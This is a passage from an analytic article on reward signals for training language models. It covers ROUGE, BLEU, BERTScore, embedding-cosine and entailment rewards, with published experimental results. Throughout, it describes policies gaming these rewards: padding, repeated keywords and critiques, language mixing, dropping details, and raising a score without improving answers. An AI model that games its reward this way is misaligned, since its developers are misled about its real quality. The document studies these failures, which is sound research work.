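Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE on a larger scale, with Reddit posts. For each post, they sampled N summaries (best-of-N), with N up to 2,048, from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, and asked people whether they preferred the one with the highest ROUGE score to the reference summary. They then repeated the test, replacing ROUGE with each of three reward models trained on human comparisons. As N grew, the preference rate for summaries chosen with ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than the rate for any of the reward models, and then fell faster.

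The distance that best-of-N moves from the original model has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples it has density N uᴺ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of an output at that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, so

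KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms and no ties, this gives 1.2 for N = 8 and 7.6 − 1.0 = 6.6 for N = 2,048. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7. Stiennon and colleagues' final reinforcement-learning policies were at distances of 14 and 18. They found that reinforcement learning moves further than best-of-N for the same gain in reward, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, selection by ROUGE stopped helping within a distance that is modest by reinforcement-learning standards.

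This test limits how well selecting by ROUGE can do. A summary that repeats the reference word for word gets a perfect ROUGE score, but it can only tie when people compare it with the reference. The reward models did not have access to the reference, so selecting by them could lead to summaries that people liked better. This difference helps explain why the preference rate peaked lower with ROUGE, but not why it then fell.

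Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often various scores agreed with a human labeler about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries always came from the same model, so a score couldn't do well just by separating good models from bad ones. Random choice would agree with the labeler half the time.

| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
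|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B human feedback, Reddit | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

On the outputs of the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE predicted which summary people preferred no better than chance. Part of the drop is due to harder comparisons, since labelers also agreed less with each other, but the reward model stayed well above chance on the same pairs. ROUGE probably did worse than the reward model because people preferred this model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time, so resembling the reference more closely was no longer an advantage.

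On Reddit posts, picking the longer summary matched labelers' choices about as often as picking the one with the higher ROUGE score. On news, it matched them more often than ROUGE did.

### Faults in the learned rewards and the references

A learned reward is still not safe to maximize. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, and their most heavily optimized policy, at a KL divergence of about 250, produced summaries as broken as any from ROUGE training. For a post whose reference summary expresses a simple wish to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary includes "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise?" Its summaries of quite different posts share the same odd phrases, and most end in a plea for help, though they still convey the rough gist of the post.

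Length also affects these comparisons. The human-feedback policies learned to write longer summaries than the references, within a limit of 48 tokens. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries people prefer from the policies that wrote them and the log of their length ratio. They then set the log ratio to zero, as if the summaries were equally long. This lowered the estimated rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

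The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. When labelers improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model scored the edit higher 89% of the time, and other people preferred it equally often. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred the edit 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. A learned reward can also reflect the preferences of the people who supply the ratings. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers liked copied text, and the resulting summarizer mostly copied.

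The reference summaries also have faults. On CNN/DailyMail, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summaries 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, similarly reports that no summarization system beat the opening sentences in human ratings of 60 summaries.

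Stiennon and colleagues suspected an error, so they read the labelers' explanations. In 20 of 143 comparisons, a labeler had rated the article's opening sentences at least 3 points above the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references are bullet-point highlights from news websites, written to appear beside the article.

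A high-scoring news summary may therefore disappoint readers either because word overlap is a crude measure of similarity or because the reference itself was poor. A perfect similarity measure would fix only the first problem. On CNN/DailyMail, it would still reward a policy for leaving out what the headline says.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best evidence for overlap rewards comes from a setting with better references and stronger models. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. BLEU is the geometric mean of the output's precision on sequences of one, two, three and four words, multiplied by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is below the reference's length r. When there are several references, a sequence can match any of them.

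Chang and colleagues took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had several leading language models write reference answers, then checked how often users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references, BLEU matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters matched them 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time. ROUGE-L performed about as well as BLEU.

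That is far above the 50 to 58% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE, but the comparisons were easier. Chang and colleagues removed ties, and the answers in Chatbot Arena generally come from two different models, one of which may be much better. Choosing by length alone also worked better here than on Reddit summaries, but BLEU still beat it by 9 points, whereas ROUGE had beaten it by at most 3. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 60.9% with one from a model of half a billion parameters, which is worse than choosing by length.

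The training experiment started with 50,000 prompts with reference answers, just under half of them written by people. The model was then trained with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where its initial answers had the lowest BLEU scores, with either BLEU or a reward model as the reward. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, equal steps | Reward model | BLEU |
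|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models, and for two of them it worked nearly as well as training on the reward model. Random rewards barely helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. The answers also did not degrade the way ROUGE-trained summaries had in 2017.

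Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so two equally good models would each score above 50%, and the second annotator may have slightly preferred the reward model's answers. The two annotators agreed only moderately.

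Later comparisons were less favourable. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 prompts, with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU as the reward, but reached 36.3 with supervised training on the same prompts and 37.3 with a reward model. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference between these results and those of Chang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues chose prompts at random. In a smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues, training on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random ones.

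*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a wider gap. A Llama model trained with a strong reward model beat Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained Llama by about 13 points on chat and creative writing. The comparison is between two finished models, so the reward is only one of several possible causes of the gap.

### When is overlap with a reference good enough?

The references have to be better than what the model already writes and of a suitable length. Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources. Its average score was 45.3 with the original references and 42.4 with those from Claude. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-ranked chatbot of the group, it scored only 34.6, practically the same as without training. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the training run cut the model's outputs off at 512,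 so the model could not have matched references of that length however well it wrote.

The score also has to penalize padding. Jiang and colleagues designed a reward that uses only the important words of the reference. A language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks keywords for each one, about 15% of the reference in total. For each key point, a program finds the longest common subsequence of keywords in the answer and the reference, and divides its length by that of the longer keyword list, so repeating keywords lowers the score. Short programs also check properties such as length and formatting. Training on this reward brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 39.8, higher than training on BLEU or the reward model did.

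When Jiang and colleagues replaced the subsequence with the share of keywords that appear in the answer, a smaller model's average score dropped from 31.1 to 17.8. The model had learned to cover more keywords by writing extremely long answers. Choosing the keywords at random, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered the average by only 4 points. So the choice of keywords mattered less than preventing the model from gaining matches through longer answers.

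Overlap is a worse guide to human judgments when the same correct answer can take many forms. When Chang and colleagues broke down results by type of task, BLEU scores matched human judgments poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. None of these experiments involved training a model specifically to summarize news, and the CNN/DailyMail references would not meet the first requirement.

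A developer with good references can also train on them directly. In these experiments, BLEU was an adequate reward mainly where supervised training was also adequate. With the same number of training steps, supervised training scored higher than GRPO with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about the same on Llama.

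## Do embedding-similarity rewards avoid the faults of ROUGE?

Embedding-similarity rewards avoid only some of the faults of ROUGE. They give credit for synonyms, and policies trained on them have mostly repeated themselves less than policies trained on ROUGE. But a wrong name or number lowers either kind of score only slightly, and recent language models trained on embedding rewards have not reliably produced better answers.

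### How BERTScore works

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. A pretrained language model processes the output and the reference separately and gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between every output token and every reference token. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

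Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between token i of the reference, which has r tokens, and token j of the output, which has c tokens. Each token counts only its best match in the other text:

recall = (1/r) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

precision = (1/c) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

As with ROUGE, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the reference is "storm closed bridge" and the output is "gale shut old bridge", with these made-up similarities:

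| | gale | shut | old | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **storm** | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **closed** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **bridge** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, so recall is 2.70/3 = 0.90. The highest values in the four columns are 0.85, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, so precision is 3.30/4 = 0.825. F1 is 0.86. The ROUGE-1 F1 for the same output is only 0.29, because "bridge" is the only shared word.

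BERTScore values bunch near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score of random sentence pairs. Their figures for German-to-English translation imply that two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83. Rescaling doesn't change any ranking, and it doesn't affect GRPO if BERTScore is the only reward, since GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In self-critical training with a mixed loss, rescaling would make the reinforcement-learning term about six times as strong relative to the likelihood term.

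BERTScore also lets any number of output tokens match the same reference token, whereas ROUGE lets each reference word be matched only once. If the output above ended "bridge bridge", and the second "bridge" also had a similarity of 0.95, precision would rise to 0.85 and F1 to 0.87. The only protection against such repetition is that a word in an unnatural position gets a different vector, which usually matches less well.

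### One vector for the whole text

The other common embedding reward reduces each text to a single vector and takes the cosine of the two:

r(y) = cos(f(y), f(y\*))

BERTScore recall and whole-text cosine similarity reward different behavior. BERTScore recall drops whenever a reference token has no close match in the output, so the policy gets a higher reward by closely matching each reference token. The cosine compares whole-text vectors from a sentence-embedding model f, so the policy can reorder and reword freely, but it can also drop a detail and lose little reward if the overall vector stays close to that of the reference.

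BERTScore's precision is an average over output tokens, so it could in principle give each token its own credit. Self-critical training and GRPO instead give every token in an output the same credit.

### Training a summarizer on BERTScore

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, used BERTScore F1 in place of ROUGE-L in self-critical training. Their summarizer was similar to the one Paulus and colleagues used. They trained it on CNN/DailyMail and on Gigaword, a dataset of short news texts with one-sentence summaries.

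One Gigaword example shows the intended benefit of embedding-similarity rewards. The reference says that an Indian share index "falls". Changing "down" to "drops" in the output raised its BERTScore from 70.03 to 73.92 (scores are multiplied by 100). Its ROUGE-L stayed at 45.62, so a ROUGE reward would not favor the better verb.

The results on CNN/DailyMail were:

| Training | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L | Repeated five-word sequences |
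|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 62.77 | 29.46 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L alone | 60.11 | 33.89 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L, mixed loss | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.82% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.41% |
| BERTScore, mixed loss | 66.64 | 31.28 | 25.98% |
| BERTScore alone | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.03% |

Training on BERTScore raised BERTScore, as expected, but it also raised ROUGE-L by 1.5 points over maximum likelihood, whereas training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore. The same happened on Gigaword. The policy trained on BERTScore also needed no likelihood term to keep its output readable.

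Crowd workers compared the BERTScore model's summaries with those of the ROUGE model trained with a mixed loss, on 500 randomly chosen items. On CNN/DailyMail, they preferred the BERTScore model's summaries for fluency by 54.0% to 31.7% and for relevance by 48.7% to 38.5%; the rest were ties.

The ROUGE model was a weak baseline, though. Paulus and colleagues had blocked repetition when generating summaries, but Li, Lei and colleagues left the block out so they could measure how much each model repeated itself. Two thirds of the five-word sequences in the ROUGE model's summaries were repeats, so almost any less repetitive text would have beaten them. A simple block on repetition might have removed much of the difference between the models.

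Less repetition can't be the whole explanation for the raters' preference. On Gigaword, the model trained with BERTScore and a mixed loss repeated more words than the ROUGE model (20.15% against 11.57%), yet raters still preferred its fluency by 40.2% to 19.6%. But nobody compared either model with the supervised one, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning on BERTScore improved the summaries or only harmed them less than ROUGE did.

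The raters also weren't asked whether the summaries were true. On CNN/DailyMail, 41.35% of the five-word sequences in the BERTScore model's summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 21.32% for the ROUGE model. Li, Lei and colleagues count this as diversity, and some of it surely is, but an abstractive summarizer can also introduce false claims when it uses new wording.

BERTScore can give clumsy phrasing a high score too. For a report on a cycling race, the model wrote that a rider "wins victory", which got a BERTScore of 91.41, exactly the same as a more natural headline with "takes victory". With the word order held fixed, changing "takes" to "wins" lowered BERTScore by 0.15 points and ROUGE-L by almost 12. ROUGE-L fell only because the reference happened to use "takes".

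### When the reward favours punctuation

Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, gave each word its own reward. Their task was to generate plausible sentences from novels, with no source text and no single reference. They embedded the words of the training corpus and stored up to 100 typical vectors for each word. If d is the distance between a generated word's vector and the nearest stored vector for that word, its reward is

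exp(−γ d²)

The setting γ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. A word scores well if its context resembles the contexts in which real writers use it.

Trained on this reward alone, the policy repeated function words and punctuation. Schmidt and Hofmann noticed that BERT seems to embed such tokens differently from other words. They instead used a mixed reward, with a weight of 0.25 on the embedding reward and 0.75 on BLEU.

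The mixture's sentences had a perplexity of 118 under GPT-2, close to the 111 for real sentences and well below the 224 for a policy trained on BLEU alone. Yet 95% of them contained direct speech, compared with 40% in the training data, and many followed a few templates such as "jacques, i'll kill him." The BLEU policy was slightly worse, at 99%. The mixture's perplexity was low despite this repetition because each sentence is plausible by itself. A summarizer is less likely to collapse this way because its output varies with the source text, but the repeated punctuation shows that contextual embeddings don't always prevent repetition.

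### Wrong names, numbers and negations

Suppose a system writes "storm closed school" for the earlier reference, "storm closed bridge". If the two shared words each have a similarity of 0.95 and "bridge" and "school" have 0.75, precision and recall are both 2.65/3, so F1 is 0.88. The true paraphrase, "gale shut old bridge", scored 0.86. The false sentence still scores higher under BERTScore, though by less than under ROUGE-1, which gives it 0.67 and the paraphrase 0.29.

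In a longer summary, an error lowers the score even less. If one token in 50 drops from 0.95 to 0.75, the score falls by 0.004. Replacing five words with synonyms that score 0.90 lowers it by 0.005. Lightly rewording the reference would therefore reduce a policy's score more than getting a name wrong.

The problem arises because language models learn a word's vector largely from the words around it. "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in similar sentences, as do "German" and "English", so the vectors within each pair are close.

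Zhang and colleagues found real cases of this when they ranked 560 machine translations by BERTScore and by human judgment. One reference says that poor knowledge of German holds job seekers back, but the translation says English. People ranked it 558th, almost the worst, while BERTScore ranked it 131st and BLEU ranked it 313th. For the reference "Currently the majority of staff are men", people ranked the translation "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" 77th, while BERTScore ranked it 525th.

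BERTScore and ROUGE-L were also tested on sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The measure was the chance that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for a random score. BERTScore got 0.685 and ROUGE-L got 0.536, compared with 0.761 and 0.740 on ordinary question pairs. BERTScore is therefore much better than ROUGE-L at detecting swaps, but it still gets about three in ten comparisons wrong.

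Later tests looked at particular kinds of error:

- **Names.** *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted translations in seven ways. BERTScore caught nearly all the other corruptions, but it failed on 95% of the texts with swapped entities (names and the like), and on average these scored higher than the clean version. A score based on shared characters failed on 98%.
- **Numbers.** In one example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. The example came from a deliberate search for changes that fool the metric, so it shows that such errors can pay, not that they usually do.
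- **Pronouns.** *MENLI* (2022) includes cases in which a sentence with the wrong gendered pronoun gets a higher BERTScore than a legitimate paraphrase.
- **Negation.** *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) retrained a sentence-embedding model to recognize negation. Its cosine then responded to negation much more strongly than before, and it handled dropped and repeated words about as well as the original. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from how the encoder was trained, and not from the use of a cosine.

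Cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings may depend a little less on shared words than BERTScore does. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) compared scores for true paraphrases that share few words with the original and false ones that share many. On one dataset, the metrics clearly scored the false paraphrases higher. On another, they tended to score the true ones higher, but this tendency was weaker for BERTScore than for sentence embeddings.

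### Embedding rewards for language models

Embedding rewards have come back with GRPO, because open-ended answers can't be checked the way math answers can. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), for example, rewards a character's answers with BERTScore F1, limited to between 0 and 1.

The most direct comparison with ROUGE is the 2025 experiment by Li, Chang and colleagues, which also included a BERTScore reward. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

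| Reward | GPT-4 grade | Human rating | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.69% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.59% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.55% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.34% |

Again BERTScore avoided the repetition that came with ROUGE. But it didn't improve the answers, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter model the GPT-4 grade fell from 3.21 to 2.47, which is lower than with ROUGE. The reward rose by about 0.25 during training. Li, Chang and colleagues call this a minimal change and suspect that the signal was too weak. But 0.25 is a lot for a score that normally lies between 0 and 1, so it seems more likely that the model learned to raise the score without improving its answers.

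PrefBERT, the proposed reward, is also a small encoder that compares an answer with a reference. But it learned to score answers from 19,000 examples with quality ratings, instead of applying a fixed matching rule. This suggests that the matching rule is a bigger problem than the embeddings.

Chang and colleagues had a more encouraging result for BERTScore in their work on BLEU. With a single reference answer from Claude, BERTScore agreed with chatbot users' preferences about as often as BLEU did. This doesn't show how well BERTScore works as a reward, because they trained with BLEU, which is simpler.

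Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, got a clearer gain from a whole-text cosine. They trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, with further rewards for the right answer and the right format. Cosines between explanations were high whatever the content, so they subtracted a second term:

r(y) = cos(f(y), f(y\*)) − cos(f(y), v)

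Here v is the average vector of a random set of texts from the dataset. Unlike BERTScore's rescaling, the second term changes which outputs score highest. An explanation that would suit any question has a vector close to v, so the second term cancels much of what it gains from the first.

Three language models judged the explanations, and their choices were used to calculate Elo ratings. The model trained on the cosine reward scored 1554, the one trained on ROUGE-L 1507 and the baseline 1467. The 47-point gap means the cosine model would win about 57% of comparisons with the ROUGE-L model, a modest advantage. The two models gave nearly the same proportion of correct answers. No people judged the explanations, and Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still game the cosine reward.

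In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on Tibetan with a cosine reward. Their bilingual encoder placed a Chinese sentence close to its Tibetan translation, so without a further check, the policy exploited the reward by often mixing the two languages. They added a reward for keeping to one script, which a short program can verify.

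GPT-5.2 then compared this model with one that had ordinary supervised training on the same data. It preferred the cosine-trained model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%, but preferred the supervised model's translations by 59.2% to 33.5%. Headlines can vary more than translations, which may explain why a reward for general meaning worked better for headlines. Surprisingly, the supervised model had higher cosine similarity on both tasks, even though the other model was trained to increase it. The reinforcement learning used only one pass over the data and a low learning rate, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when a policy raises cosine similarity as far as it can.

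Longer training can reveal exploits that don't appear in a short run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human ones, using a prompted language model to measure similarity. When the reward was recall alone, the model wrote more and more critiques. Switching to F1 helped until late in training, when the model began repeating identical critiques. Its reward then rose while its final judgments got worse. BERTScore uses embeddings instead, but its F1 could be exploited in the same way because its formula doesn't limit repeated matches.

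A repair for factual errors is to add a scorer that responds to them. *MENLI* found that the best overall metrics, averaged over ordinary and adversarial tests, always included an entailment model. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) builds this into a GRPO reward for short answers about images:

S = α × similarity + (1 − α) × [β × entailment + (1 − β) × entity match]

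The entailment term checks whether the answer and the reference imply or contradict each other, and the entity term is the F1 over their names and other entities. With α = β = 0.5, a false answer with a similarity of 0.95, an entailment score of 0 and an entity match of 0.5 gets S = 0.60. A true paraphrase with a similarity of 0.85 and scores of 1 on the other two terms gets S = 0.93. The reward is +1 if S is above a threshold and −1 otherwise, so a policy gains nothing by raising the similarity of an answer that already passes.

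## What happens when a summary is rewarded for being entailed by its source?

When the reward is the probability that the source entails the summary, summaries become more faithful and shorter. In the main experiment, people judged the summary fully supported by its article in 57% of ratings, up from 27%. Part of this gain came from leaving details out, and the classifier used for the reward continued to accept invented names, numbers and job titles.

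A text entails a statement if a person who believed the text would conclude that the statement is true. "The storm closed the old bridge on Monday" entails "a bridge closed". It doesn't entail "the storm damaged the bridge", which is plausible but unsupported. An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and usually predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A neutral statement in a summary is also a fault, since everything in the summary should come from the source.

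### Entailed by the reference or by the source?

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) used an early entailment reward, which averaged the probability that the reference summary entails each sentence of the output. Pasunuru and Bansal reasoned that the article entails the reference, so it must also entail anything the reference entails. They had also tried the full article as the premise, but this worked less well, most likely because their classifier had not been trained on such long premises.

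The argument fails when the reference contains information that isn't in the article, as some CNN/DailyMail references do. A reward based on the reference also gives a low score to a true statement that the reference omits, so, like ROUGE, it depends on one person's choice of content. A reward based on the source avoids both problems.

Very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the average by a length ratio:

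reward = average entailment probability × (output length ÷ reference length)

Multiplying the average by the length overcorrects. If all sentences are equally long, the reward is proportional to the sum of their entailment probabilities, so any extra sentence raises it, even one that the source probably doesn't entail. For example, with a 40-word reference, an output of two 20-word sentences, each with a probability of 0.9, gets a reward of 0.90. Adding a third 20-word sentence with a probability of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.63 but raises the reward to 0.95. In practice, the mixed loss limited this padding, and the best version also limited it by alternating the entailment reward with a ROUGE reward from one batch to the next.

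The average entailment score rose only slightly, from 27.2% to 29.0%, and training on ROUGE-L alone had already raised it to 28.2%. Crowd workers preferred the best combined model's summaries to those of See and colleagues' copying model on relevance, by 55 to 34 with 11 ties. But the relevance question covered importance and redundancy as well as correctness, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries had become more accurate.

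### Reranking summaries by entailment

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested the classifiers more directly. They left the summarizer as it was and used entailment only to choose among its candidate summaries. If N(d, s) is the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s, a summary with n sentences scores

(1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

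Each summary sentence gets the highest entailment score from any single source sentence, because support from one is enough. These scores are then averaged because every summary sentence needs support. A summary sentence that correctly combines two source sentences may get a low score, because neither entails it alone.

Falke and colleagues first had crowd workers check 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of three systems. The workers found errors in 26% of the summaries from Chen and Bansal's system, which was trained with reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and in 8% of those from See and colleagues' older model, which had lower ROUGE scores. Falke and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each system rewrites. Common errors included giving a verb the wrong subject and attributing a quotation to the wrong person.

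They then reranked candidates from Chen and Bansal's system. On 107 validation articles with at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates, the system's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Reranking with BERT lowered this to 28.0%. Two other classifiers lowered the error rate slightly, and two raised it. One of the two that raised it had the same design as Pasunuru and Bansal's classifier but different training data, and did no better than a random order (51.4% against 50.7%).

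BERT wasn't available for the final test, so the team used a weaker classifier, ESIM, to choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM's choices improved 11 summaries and made 14 worse, which is consistent with no effect. Choosing from 100 candidates instead of five also gives a classifier more chances to mistake an incorrect summary for a good one.

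In one example of these errors, the source sentence reports that a house built for a former Australian prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers gave this false claim at least a 94% probability of being entailed. Nearly all of its words come from the source, and entailment classifiers are known to rely on shared words as a shortcut.

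*Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes, 2020) found that classifiers trained on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models, were significantly more accurate on the same ranking task.

### The reward and the two settings

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier trained on the same adversarial data, but with 11 billion parameters. It could take the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Their summarizers were T5 models of three sizes, first given supervised training on XSum. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

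r = (1 − α) r_NLI + α r_KL

r_NLI is the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary. The policy receives this reward only at the end-of-summary token, because the classifier needs a complete text. The other term, r_KL = log(π₀ ÷ π), is the usual KL penalty, where π₀ is the supervised model and π is the policy. In Stiennon and colleagues' notation, α = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.11 and α = 0.2 to β = 0.25.

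A standard result gives the policy that maximizes this kind of reward on average. It reweights the supervised model's probabilities:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × P(entailed)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. Suppose the supervised model finds two summaries equally likely, and the classifier gives them entailment probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50. Under the ideal policy, the first is about 470 times as likely as the second with α = 0.1, but only about 15 times with α = 0.2. Training stops long before it reaches this ideal, but the formula shows how much weaker the restraint is with α = 0.1.

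Roit and colleagues' two main models differ in sampling temperature as well as α. A higher temperature makes the policy pick less likely words more often. One model used α = 0.1 with a temperature of 1, and the other used α = 0.2 with a temperature of 0.3. In a wider set of runs that varied α and temperature separately, lowering α and raising the temperature each increased the entailment rate and reduced ROUGE.

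### What readers found

XSum suits this experiment because its references often contain details that the source lacks. Each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the source is the rest of the article. An earlier study found that the source entails only about 20% of the references, so a model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported details.

Eleven trained raters judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters per summary. They answered yes or no to whether each summary was comprehensible, whether the article supported everything in it (attribution), whether it captured the main idea (salience) and whether it was concise. They were instructed to answer no for even a slight fault. The table gives results for the largest summarizer, which also has 11 billion parameters. Q² is a question-answering scorer that was not used in the reward.

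| System | Entailment rate | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.93 | 41.08 | 45.32 | 21.69 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.54 | 43.01 | 43.84 | 20.74 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| α = 0.2, temperature 0.3 | 83.17 | 48.40 | 44.80 | 20.14 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| α = 0.1, temperature 1 | 94.66 | 54.84 | 41.77 | 17.72 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
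| Reference summaries | – | – | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

Human attribution ratings rose by 29 points, almost as much as the entailment rate, which rose by 31. The reported margins of error, around 5 points either way, are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if three ratings of the same summary were independent, but a gain this large is still well beyond chance. Nearly all the summaries (98.7%) remained comprehensible, unlike those that Paulus and colleagues got from training on ROUGE.

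The classifier was more useful as a reward than as a filter. The filtered baseline is a supervised model trained only on the 60% of examples whose references the classifier accepted. It was rated just 4 points higher on attribution than the ordinary supervised model, a difference that could be due to chance.

The most faithful model's ROUGE-1 score fell by 3.5 points, but this is weak evidence against its summaries because raters found only 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported. Its summaries also became 18% shorter, which is more of a concern, but their salience ratings rose, so they had not become accurate by leaving out the main idea. However, raters' answers to the separate questions may have influenced each other. A rater who spots an invented detail may also be less inclined to say that the summary captures the main idea. Shorter summaries also have an obvious advantage on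 conciseness.

The supervised model was already mostly faithful on Reddit posts, so there was less room to improve. The entailment rate rose from 94.11 to 99.39, while ROUGE and length barely changed. No raters judged these summaries.

### How the policy raised its reward

To see what the policy had learned, Roit and colleagues compared its summaries of 200 validation articles at checkpoints 4,000 training steps apart, with α = 0.2. They studied 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, for example shortening "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". The main claim changed in 16 cases, and who or what the claim was about changed in 8. Some summaries fell into more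 than one group.

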